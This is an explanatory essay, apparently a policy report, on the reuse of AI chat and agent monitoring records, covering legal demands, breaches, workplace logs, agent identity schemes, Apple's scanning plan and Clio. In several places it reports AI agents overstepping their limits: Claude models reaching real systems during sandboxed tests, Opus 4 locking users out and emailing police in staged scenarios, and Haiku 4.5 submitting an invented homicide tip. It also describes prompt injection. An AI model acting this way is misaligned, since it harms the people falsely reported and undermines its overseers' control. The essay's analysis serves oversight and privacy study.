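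In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website. The suspect had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shown the agent some of his prompts, including a harmless one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The investigators asked OpenAI for information about whoever had typed those prompts, but identified him from other things he had told the agent.

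Police usually use a warrant to get the contents of a named account, but here they used one to find out who had written some text. If police have no account name, a company may have to search every user's stored chats to find a match. The aim here was plainly legitimate, but the same method could identify someone who asked about an abortion or a protest.

The companies' transparency reports include the number of government requests for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the latest figures, but not how many requests led to disclosure. The numbers in brackets are requests after which the company provided data.

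| Company and period | Requests for account details and other non-content data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

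In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts and provided data in one of ten emergency requests. These numbers are tiny for a service with a billion weekly users. But requests for content grew about elevenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, much faster than ChatGPT's audience.

Police often find chats on a suspect's phone and never contact the AI company, so these cases don't appear in the figures. The figures also leave out cases in which a company contacts the police first, and OpenAI has not said how often it does this. American companies are allowed to report national security demands only in broad bands, so Anthropic's figure for 2024 is "0-99".

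In one such case, the referral gave police evidence as well as a warning. According to a police affidavit from Palm Beach County, Florida, described by TechSpot, OpenAI told the FBI about a user who repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police found that he had sent her anonymous messages, and said the chats made the threats more credible. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. A promise to disclose content only under a warrant would not have kept these chats from the police, because OpenAI chose to report them.

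Police can also have a record preserved before they have permission to read it. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. Under American law, such a request can require a company to keep data for 90 days while investigators seek a warrant or other legal process. This is a reasonable way to protect evidence, but data due for deletion after 30 days can be kept longer without a judge's involvement.

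### Training on flagged chats

A company can find new uses for its own records without a court's permission. Since September 2025, Anthropic has used consumers' chats for training unless they opt out, and it may still process flagged content from users who opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* stated that Anthropic could detach flagged content from the user's ID and use it to train safety classifiers and "internal generative models". Anthropic could also link the content back to the user later to enforce its rules. The content was therefore never fully anonymous, although the people training a model might not see whose it was.

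Using flagged chats to train a classifier stays close to the original purpose and could help people like Owen, because if reviewers label his message as harmless, the next version may learn not to flag similar ones. Training a generative model on them departs further from that purpose, because such a model can do far more than detect misuse. In either case, a chat flagged by mistake can be used for training even if the user opted out. These chats tend to be about violence, sex or despair, which people may most want to keep out of training.

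Google lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among its reasons for processing Gemini chats. It promises not to use temporary chats to train its AI models, but it is unclear whether those models include safety classifiers. Users' settings don't control whether Google anonymises their chats and uses the data to improve its services.

Internal reuse of chats is hard to undo. When Claude users delete a chat or turn off training, Anthropic leaves their data in models it has already trained. It can also keep de-identified copies made for training for up to five years. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule likewise excludes chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. A company could reduce the problem by using flagged chats only to train detection models and leaving out those that reviewers dismiss, unless the user agrees.

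### Breaches

Thieves can also take chats, without having to show that they are relevant or tell the user. The Discord breach exposed identity documents, but chat logs can be exposed too. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone else had found it first.

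Safety records could make such a leak worse. Someone who stole millions of ordinary chats would have to search them for blackmail material. Flags and scores would make that search much easier by showing which users had written about suicide, violence or sex. Under Anthropic's current retention limits, a breach in 2033 could still reveal how a classifier had scored a conversation from 2026.

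## What does monitoring an AI agent reveal about the person using it?

A chatbot's safety log mostly holds what the user typed and what the chatbot answered. An AI agent, which uses software, files and accounts to carry out tasks for a person, can leave a record of everything it opened. Much of that record is material the user never typed, and other people wrote some of it.

### Why companies log agents closely

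A chatbot's mistakes are usually visible in the chat. But an agent can email a customer, delete a folder or pay the wrong person, and then report that the task is done. To find out what happened, somebody needs to know which files it opened, what it did to them and in what order.

The text an agent reads can also mislead it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user. Suppose an agent sends £300 to a stranger. The user may have asked for the payment, the agent may have made a mistake, or a web page may have contained hidden instructions. An investigator can't tell which happened from the log entry "opened web page, 10:02". They need the text of the page, but recording that text makes the log more intrusive.

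Logs can be valuable long after the event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that were meant to have no internet access. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 test records, and later found the fourth in a set the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records from testing, training and other work. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that matched. The search found nothing else as serious.

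Without the records, Anthropic could not have warned the affected organisations. But the search also shows how easily a company can now search old logs for something it wasn't looking for when it made them. The same method would work for searching a customer's logs for any subject.

### An agent books a medical appointment

Suppose Helen, who runs the payroll at a furniture company, asks the agent on her work account to book her next clinic appointment for a morning when she's free and check that her insurance covers it. The agent searches her email for the clinic, reads her calendar, signs in to her insurer's website and fills in the clinic's booking form. If she had asked a chatbot how to do this instead, the log would hold only her question and some advice.

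| Where the agent went | What the log might hold | What it discloses about Helen | Who else it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | A search for "clinic" and the text of a letter it found | She is having fertility treatment, and the last round failed | Her partner, whose test results are in the letter, and the doctor who wrote it |
| Calendar | Four weeks of entries | She has a call with a recruiter on Tuesday | A colleague whose disciplinary meeting she has to attend |
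| Insurer | Her policy page and the answer about cover | Her past claims, and how many more rounds the insurer will pay for | Her partner and her son, who are on the same policy |
| Browser | The pages it opened and the completed form | Her home address and date of birth, and where she will be on Thursday at nine | Her sister, whom she named as an emergency contact |

Helen chose to use the agent and may have seen a notice that her employer logs it, but the five other people in the table didn't choose to have it used, and most will never know the log exists. A human secretary who booked the appointment would learn many of the same things but wouldn't leave the employer a transcript.

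The example is invented, but current products can record this much. Enkrypt AI, which sells monitoring for ChatGPT Enterprise, lists what it can read through OpenAI's compliance logs, including messages from custom agent runs, the contents of uploaded files, and the queries sent to connected apps along with their results. If those results include Helen's letter, the log contains a copy.

### Who reads the log

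OpenAI may check Helen's task for misuse, much as it checks chats. Her employer has more reasons to check it. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* explains how organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu can connect their logs to software that detects security threats, prevents leaks of sensitive data or gathers evidence for legal cases.

The security team might come across Helen's letter first. Leak-prevention software looks for sensitive information, including health data that privacy laws protect, so the most private document in the log may be the one that triggers an alert. The analyst has good reason to open it, because an agent that copies medical letters from a payroll account could be leaking an employee's file. The analyst will have read the letter before working out that it is Helen's own.

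A manager who wants to know how much work employees do could rank them by their AI usage. According to Particle News' *OpenAI adds detailed usage analytics and spend controls to ChatGPT Enterprise*, administrators can see how many credits each person uses, broken down by product and model. OpenAI presents this as a way to control costs, and employees can see their own figures.

Lawyers might want the log too. If Helen claims that the company dismissed her because of her treatment, the log could help her prove that somebody there knew about it. The company's lawyers could also learn about the recruiter from the log.

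None of these uses requires the employer to collect anything new. *Codex Enterprise Analytics and Compliance APIs* (2026), a technical guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, shows that activity from five places, including the command line and Slack, goes into one set of logs. Those logs supply usage dashboards, security software and legal discovery.

In OpenAI's system, only a workspace owner can grant access to the content of conversations, and OpenAI logs each request for the data. This should stop a curious supervisor, but it can't stop an employer that has decided to read the logs. Employees can lock a chat with a PIN, but OpenAI still includes its messages in the compliance logs. The logs platform keeps data for 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who want it for longer to download it continuously. The employer then decides how long to keep the downloaded copies.

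OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* says that since December 2025 customers have received this data, including logs of Codex use, as files that nobody can alter. Investigators need unalterable files because an intruder may start by editing the log. But this also prevents Helen from having her letter removed once it is in a file.

Other suppliers offer similar tools. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Purview software audits every interaction with the Copilot assistant and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. Anthropic has offered a compliance interface to businesses on its Claude Enterprise plan since August 2025.

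Employers have a strong case for keeping such logs. They may have to answer for what an agent does with their accounts, and a log can also protect staff. If an agent deletes the payroll, for example, the log could show that Helen didn't tell it to.

### Have employers used these logs against staff?

Illingworth wrote in September 2026 that no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool. An employer may give another reason for a dismissal, so such a case could easily stay hidden, but the lack of any public example is some evidence that the practice is still rare.

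Employers have used other workplace records this way. After a single report of misuse at its contact centre in Dundee, BT reviewed three months of Microsoft Teams messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553, and the judge found that the managers had approached the matter with "a completely closed mind". This legal remedy took a year and came after BT had already read the messages.

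Software also makes it practical to assess everyone rather than search for one person's misconduct. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses AI from OpenAI to analyse customer calls and score staff against more than 50 criteria. A log of agent tasks would be easier to score than calls because it is already text, with a name and a time on every line.

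Such scores can leave out what matters about a job. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. She often needed interpreters for patients who spoke little English, which a count of minutes doesn't show. Managers could make the same mistake with agent logs. Someone who checks an agent's work carefully will finish fewer tasks than someone who accepts whatever it produces, and so may look less productive.

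The EU's AI Act regulates both logs and the monitoring of workers, but these duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that books appointments is unlikely to qualify. An AI system that monitors and evaluates the performance or behaviour of workers does. If Helen's employer used such a system to score staff from their agent logs, three duties would apply:

- The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
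- The employer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, data protection law in particular, says otherwise.
- The employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it starts to use the system.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU institutions agreed in 2026 on amendments that delay them until 2 December 2027.

Telling workers matters because Helen could then stop using the agent for personal errands. But the Act doesn't require her consent, and its logging duty would create a second log, of how the system scored her. A manager who only read the agent logs, or sorted a spreadsheet by credits used, would probably not trigger these duties, although data protection and employment law would still apply. The British government held a consultation, which closed on 30 September 2026, on whether to have a statutory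 code of practice for workplace monitoring, a duty to consult unions before monitoring begins, or only guidance.

### Giving agents an identity

An employer's log is useful only to someone who knows which employer to ask. If agents make forty fake bookings at Helen's clinic, the clinic can see the bookings but may not know whose agents made them. Several companies therefore want every agent to carry an identity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppliers such as Okta and Ping Identity register each agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation and keep a continuous record of what it does.

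The argument for making agents identify their users is that a person who has lost money needs somebody to hold responsible. Restrictions on agents prevent some harm, and a public reputation discourages some more, but neither meets that need. He et al. point out that one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". The drawback is that the companies an agent deals with usually learn who its user is. If Helen's agent had to identify her everywhere, each clinic whose prices it compared would learn that she was looking.

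Their paper describes a Chinese national system intended to avoid this. The authors helped to build it or work for institutions involved in it, and its public launch was due in the third quarter of 2026. It divides the information between two government bodies:

1. A person proves who they are to the Ministry of Public Security, with a face scan among other checks. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency, a reference number but no name.
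2. The person links an agent to that number. The Center issues the agent a digital credential, which confirms that a verified person stands behind it without saying who.
3. When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service keeps the proof as a record of which agent called and when.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry to say whose it is.

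The ministry can identify only the person and the Center only the agent, an arrangement the paper calls "split-knowledge binding". A thief would need both databases to link the two, and a shop or clinic has no name to leak or sell. This is a real improvement on a single register of everybody's agents. Services that don't need accountability can also accept agents without proof, so Helen's agent could look up opening hours without providing any. Linking an agent is voluntary under current law, though it will feel less so if most services start to require it.

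The system protects people much better from companies than from the state. Nothing technical stops the two bodies from answering an improper order, and nobody has to tell the person that a trace took place. Each body may log its own half of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the two halves to check whether the trace was justified. The Ministry of Public Security also runs China's police, so when the police trace an agent, the second order goes to their own ministry. The paper acknowledges that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better.

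The paper also acknowledges the risk of function creep, citing Koops. An authority that may trace agents only for serious crimes could later do so for minor infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance, and the paper concedes that this "cannot be solved at the protocol layer". If the law permits more kinds of tracing order, the same two databases can be used to fulfil them without any change to the code. The paper recommends independent oversight, powers that expire unless renewed, and published statistics on tracing as reforms the system still needs.

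Some tracing wouldn't require an order. Each agent has the same public address everywhere, so services that compare records can build a profile of what it does. The paper acknowledges that an agent which books one household's appointments can reveal whose it is through the bookings alone, even if it never gives any service its owner's name. The Center can also link all the agents that belong to one person and block them at the formal request of authorised agencies. Blocking would seriously affect someone who relied on agents to bank or work, and the paper leaves open how that person could appeal.

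### Agents that contact the authorities

An agent that can send email can also report the person it works for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes tests of how the models responded to serious wrongdoing. In staged scenarios where Opus 4 had command-line access and was told to act boldly or take initiative, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the police and journalists. In one scenario, it reported a fictional drug company for falsifying clinical trial results.

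These tests gave Claude unusual freedom and unusual instructions, so they don't show that it would report an ordinary user. Anthropic warned customers against giving such instructions, because the model might act on incomplete or misleading information. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because the company thinks Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet.

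One reasonable objection to that rule is that people would praise a human assistant who reported a company for hiding deaths in a drug trial, and an agent that reads every file may be the only one to notice. But a human assistant can ask a colleague whether there is an innocent explanation, and has a job and a reputation to lose by being wrong. An agent may see only one folder out of fifty. An enemy of the user could also plant false evidence in an email, using prompt injection to get the user reported to the police.

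The number of tasks makes this worse. If agents carried out a billion tasks a week and wrongly reported someone in one of every million, they would make a thousand false reports a week. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a chat, a trained reviewer is supposed to read it before anyone calls the police. An agent that contacts the police directly skips that step. It could instead raise its concern with a human reviewer, who could at least look in the other forty-nine folders.

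An AI agent has already sent the police a false report, although it did not concern a user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website during a test. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the form was on a Philadelphia police site that asks for information about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions told it not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street where the murder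 took place, although the page contained no description.

The tip went to spam, and no detective acted on it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, more than two months later. The company told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

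If the agent had been working for a customer, detectives might have looked for that customer as a witness to a murder. The customer's best defence would have been a detailed log showing that they had asked for something else.

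## Can monitoring be built to resist reuse?

So far, companies, courts and governments have mostly decided who can use a log and for what. Some engineers try to limit that control by building monitoring systems that cannot do certain things, no matter who gives the order. Every such design makes some kinds of reuse impossible but relies on promises to prevent others.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

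In August 2021 Apple announced its plan for client-side scanning, in which iPhones would look for known child abuse images among the photographs people uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla set out the method in Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*. It had five steps:

1. Apple would take the hashes of known images from child-safety organisations and scramble, or "blind", each one with a secret key. It would put the results in a table, fill the empty places with random values and send every iPhone a copy.
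2. Before uploading a photograph, the phone would compute its hash with NeuralHash, a program that does much the same job as PhotoDNA. The hash told the phone which place in the table to look at, but the phone could not tell whether the entry there was a match, another picture's hash or random filler.
3. The phone would use its own hash and the table entry to make an encryption key. With that key it would lock a "safety voucher", and send the voucher to Apple without the key.
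4. Apple's server would try to work out the same key. It could succeed only if the photograph matched an image on the list. Otherwise the voucher stayed shut.
5. Inside each matching voucher was a second locked layer, which held a low-resolution copy of the photograph, and one piece of the key to that layer. Apple needed about 30 pieces from the same account to open any of them.

Phones would also send some dummy vouchers, which would open at step four but hold useless pieces, so that Apple could not count an account's real matches before the account reached the threshold. Once it did, Apple would check the low-resolution copies with a second hash, and an employee would look at them. If they showed child abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

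The inner lock used threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For example, if the secret is 7 and two pieces should be enough to recover it, the pieces can be points on a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount, say 3, at each step: 10 at step one, 13 at step two, 16 at step three. Anyone with two points can draw the line and see where it starts. Someone with only one point can't learn anything about the secret, because a line through that point could start at any height.

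For a threshold of 30, the line becomes a curve:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₂₉*x*²⁹

Here *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. It takes 30 points to determine the curve; with only 29, *s* could still be any value. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that the size of a share gives no hint about the secret. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares, any ten of which are enough to recover it.

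### How often it would have been wrong

Apple (2021) compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and set a threshold of 30 matches to keep the probability of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, someone with a million photographs should expect one false match and would be extremely unlikely to have 30.

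A calculation like this is valid only if false matches happen independently. NeuralHash is designed to give near-identical pictures the same hash, so if a parent took forty shots of one scene and one falsely matched, all forty could.

People could also produce false matches deliberately. Outsiders recovered a pre-release version of NeuralHash that same August. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had built images whose hashes matched those of quite different pictures, and had published a toolkit for making more. Apple planned to catch such images with a second hash, kept secret on its servers, and to have an employee look at any that got through. These checks would probably have protected most victims of a prank, but a large number of fake matches could still have overwhelmed the reviewers.

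### Who controls the list

Apple's cryptography limited what the company could learn from photographs that were not on the list but, like PhotoDNA, did not restrict which images could be added to it.

Reuse was the main objection in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by fourteen computer security specialists. Abelson and colleagues argue that a government that wanted to identify dissidents might only need to have pictures of protest figures added to the images the scanner looks for. Apple could also lower the match threshold, or scan photographs that never left the phone.

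Apple had answered much of this in August, after the first wave of criticism:

- It would accept a hash only if at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had submitted it independently.
- Every user in the world would get the same software and the same list, so Apple could not give one suspect a special list.
- Apple would publish a short fingerprint of the whole encrypted list. Users could compare it with the one on their phone, and invited auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing.
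- Apple's reviewers would see that a picture of a protest was not child abuse, and Apple would refuse any request to report it.

Abelson and colleagues object that two governments can cooperate, and ask what Apple would do with a list submitted by Russia and Belarus. The Chinese scheme that splits knowledge of an agent's owner between two bodies has the same weakness. Abelson and colleagues also doubt that Apple would always refuse government demands, because it had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

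Apple's plan was far harder to misuse than scanning on a company's own servers, where the company can read every photograph and change the list of images it searches for without anyone outside noticing. But it was riskier than no scanning at all, because it would have put a search tool on more than a billion devices and relied mainly on Apple's resolve to prevent wider use.

The plan also gave up a lot of detection. It would have missed new abuse images, grooming, anyone with fewer than 30 known images, and anyone who turned off iCloud Photos.

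Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and later scrapped it, as *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* notes. It made that decision in December 2022 and defended it the following year with an argument its critics had used, that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

### Lists the public can check

A list of hashes of child abuse material has to stay hidden, or abusers could test their files against it. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer proposed ways to let people check such a list without seeing it.

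The company first publishes a commitment, a number that fixes the list's contents without revealing them. The system then provides three safeguards that Apple's plan could not. Outside groups can certify that they approve the exact list the company committed to, and anybody can verify their certificates. The company can prove that a particular lawful picture, such as a famous photograph of a protest, is not on the list. And users whose pictures were wrongly matched eventually find out.

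The second kind of proof covers only the pictures somebody thinks to ask about. A government could add an obscure photograph that circulates within one banned party, and no newspaper would know to request a proof for it. The certificates are only as trustworthy as the groups that sign them. These proofs barely affect detection, because the scan stays the same. They also address the imperceptible part of function creep, as Koops defines it. A company could still widen its list, but it would find it much harder to do so unnoticed.

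No such list exists for conversations, since a classifier that scores threats has no set of entries to commit to. A company could commit to the exact version of the model. Outsiders would then know when the model changed, but they still wouldn't know what it flags.

### Patterns without names

Conversations need a different approach. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. The system reports what large groups of users are doing and is meant to reveal nothing about any one of them.

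Suppose Owen, the warehouse worker, had brought his complaint to Claude. Clio would have Claude answer a fixed question about the chat, such as what the user wants, and tell it to omit private details. Claude might answer that the user wants advice on a dispute with a manager. Software then converts this summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups it with similar summaries. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst would learn that a lot of people ask about workplace disputes, without seeing Owen's messages.

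Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 real conversations. About 10 percent contained details that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5 percent in the summaries and to zero in the group descriptions. These ratings came from a model that had been right on 98 percent of 1,237 examples. In another test, Clio assigned 94 percent of nearly 20,000 invented chats to the right topic.

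This kind of analysis can make other monitoring fairer. It showed that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. It can also measure how common a problem is without accusing anyone. Anthropic used it to estimate that requests breaking its election rules made up about one in 50,000 conversations (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026).

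### What Clio does for enforcement

Clio's privacy depends on settings that Anthropic changes when it looks for misuse. It removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic limits this access to a small number of authorised employees and says it takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. On its help page, Anthropic promises that no employee gets access to raw conversations, but the promise applies to using Clio to study broad patterns.

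There is a good reason for the change. The private version of Clio discards groups that don't have many members, so it cannot find one person planning an attack. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit for rare misuse. With the protections off, Clio found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also found a network using one elaborate prompt to generate sexual role play, and several accounts illegitimately reselling access to Claude. Before the 2024 American elections, it led to the removal of accounts that were mostly generating campaign material.

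Clio is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Abelson and colleagues observe that democracies have partly protected people from the state by making searches expensive. They put the average cost of an American wiretap in 2020 at $119,000, which would pay for Clio to analyse about 240 million conversations at its 2024 price.

### What has changed since 2024

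Anthropic has opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions and received only group descriptions and counts, which Anthropic's staff had checked by hand. When such studies find violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its safety team (Anthropic, 2026). The research therefore now informs enforcement, although the results don't name accounts.

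One safeguard against misuse has also disappeared. The 2024 paper lists among its safeguards that Clio "does not support analysis based on geography", but the election study of October 2026 gives figures for conversations in the United States. Anthropic may have selected the American conversations before running the tool, and a whole country is a very large group. Still, the old limit would have ruled out mapping who asks about abortion in each town, and the public now has to trust that nobody will do this.

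Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a harder case in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio. They assumed an attacker who already knew a few facts about someone and could plant conversations in the data. The attacker targeted invented medical chats and recovered the person's illness in up to 65 percent of cases, and was almost never wrong when confident. The success rate fell as the number of chats grew.

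Anthropic considers the attack possible but wildly impractical, since the attacker wouldn't know when a study would run and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample of enormous traffic. This is probably true for now. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this protection comes from the volume of traffic, not the system's design. They want a formal guarantee, such as differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that removing any one person's data would barely change the results. Tamkin and colleagues had considered this and found it hard to apply to written descriptions.

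Neither test covers what Anthropic does internally, which is where the protections are removed. The threat model behind the Imperial audit explicitly excludes internal use.

### Sealed hardware

Some processors can hide a program's data from the company that owns the computer by encrypting the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the user's phone can withhold data unless that fingerprint appears on a public list. Apple uses a check of this kind in Private Cloud Compute, a system it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone.

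A chatbot company could run its safety classifier this way. If the company added a category, the fingerprint would change, and outsiders who had the published code could find out why. They would still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers with physical access to such chips have repeatedly extracted secrets from them.

The main drawback is that human review becomes harder. If nothing can leave the sealed system, no reviewer can notice that Owen was asking about tribunal deadlines, and no one can warn his manager if he wasn't. If the software releases flagged chats, the rule for releasing them needs scrutiny. To find slow misuse, the system would also have to keep records of each account for months, creating an archive, though only approved software could open it. Anthropic's plan to let businesses store their own logs provides part of the benefit more simply, but a court could still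 order a business to hand them over.

### Checks that report to nobody

Apple's 2021 announcement included a second, less well-known check. If parents turned it on, software on a child's phone would blur sexually explicit pictures in the Messages app and ask whether the child really wanted to see them. The software would not notify Apple, and it would not notify anyone else if the child was 13 or older. Parents of younger children could choose to be notified if the child viewed a picture, and the phone would tell the child so beforehand.

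When this check raises a false alarm, a child sees a warning over a harmless picture. Mark, the father who lost his Google account over photographs he took for a doctor, would have lost nothing under a check like this. But notifying even one person can do harm. Abelson and colleagues point out that most threats to children come from people they know, and a notice could go to a parent the child has reason to fear.

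These checks help people who want help, but a determined abuser will dismiss a warning. They also can't detect patterns across users, because a check on a phone has access only to its owner's messages, whereas a spam filter on a server learns from millions of accounts. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a classifier that shows a helpline number or refuses a request and then discards the score. OpenAI said it was not calling the police in cases of suicide and self-harm anyway, so discarding the score in those cases would give up fairly little.

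### Deleting early

Once a chat is deleted, nobody can subpoena, steal or reinterpret it. But deletion protects only past chats, and a company can store future ones for longer. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a five-year storage period for users who let the company train on their chats. A court can also suspend deletion, as the New York court did with ChatGPT.

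Early deletion hinders the search for slow misuse more than the other designs do. Suppose somebody asks one worrying question a week for twelve weeks, and a company investigates after eight such questions. If the company deletes everything after 30 days, it never holds more than five of the questions at once, so it never investigates.

The company could delete the text of flagged conversations and keep only a count. A count of seven biology flags is much less useful to a divorce lawyer than the seven conversations, but a reviewer couldn't use it to check whether the flags were mistakes.

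Apple's threshold suggests a better compromise. Software could lock each suspicious chat when storing it and include one piece of the key, so that staff could read none of a user's suspicious chats until there were eight pieces to combine. A single angry message like Owen's would stay locked until the company deleted it. But a crime novelist would reach eight within a week. A real threat made only once would also stay locked, so urgent cases would need a separate route to a reviewer. The company's servers also handle every chat unencrypted before storing it, so without sealed hardware, users would have to trust the company not to make a second copy.

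### The designs compared

The table rates how well each design resists the six kinds of expansion. "Blocked" means the system as built cannot expand in that way. "Visible" means the operator could expand it, but outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing. "Promise" means outsiders have only the operator's word that it won't. A company can replace any of these systems, so even a "blocked" rating applies only while the current design is in use.

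| Design | Purpose | People covered | Data collected | Recipients | Length of storage | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 plan | Partly visible | Visible | Blocked below the threshold, otherwise visible | Promise | Promise | Promise |
| Publicly verifiable list | Visible | Promise | Promise | Promise | Promise | Promise |
| Clio for research | Promise | Promise | Promise | Mostly blocked, since only group results leave | Promise | Mostly blocked, since results rarely point to a person |
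| Clio for safety | Promise | Promise | Promise | Promise | Promise | Promise |
| Sealed hardware | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Promise, once a flag leaves |
| On-device check that sends nothing | Visible | Visible | Visible | Blocked until a software update | Blocked until a software update | Blocked until a software update |
| Early deletion | Blocked for deleted chats | Promise | Promise | Blocked for deleted chats | Promise | Blocked for deleted chats |

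## Which legal and institutional limits have held?

A company can replace any of these designs, so a lasting limit has to be enforceable by someone outside it. Courts and regulators have tested several such limits. The limits have worked fairly well at stopping governments from ordering companies to watch everyone, but much less well at stopping companies from doing it voluntarily.

### Purpose limitation

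The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a legal ban on function creep. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", forbids new uses incompatible with those purposes, and requires organisations to delete or anonymise the data once they no longer need them.

Article 6(4) sets out how to judge whether a new use is compatible. Suppose a chatbot company wants to sell advertising based on its safety flags, so that someone flagged for self-harm at three in the morning sees an advert for sleeping pills the next day. Unless the user consents or a law authorises the new use, the company has to consider at least five factors:

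- **The link between the purposes.** The company flagged the chat to keep the user safe, which has nothing to do with selling pills.
- **The context.** People who confide in a chatbot at night don't expect it to tell advertisers how they feel.
- **The kind of data.** A self-harm flag says something about a person's health, and the GDPR protects health data more strictly than most.
- **The consequences.** The advert could do serious harm to someone in a crisis, or reveal their state of mind to whoever is sitting beside them.
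- **The safeguards.** Encryption and pseudonyms help little, because the advert still has to reach the person who was flagged.

The plan fails on all five. The company could instead ask for consent, which would have to be explicit for health data. It could also list advertising among its purposes from the start. It would still need a legal ground, but the compatibility test would not apply because the use would not be new. The protection therefore depends largely on how broadly a company may describe its purposes. European data protection authorities said in 2013 that phrases such as "IT-security purposes" are usually too vague without more detail, and "safety" on its own seems no better.

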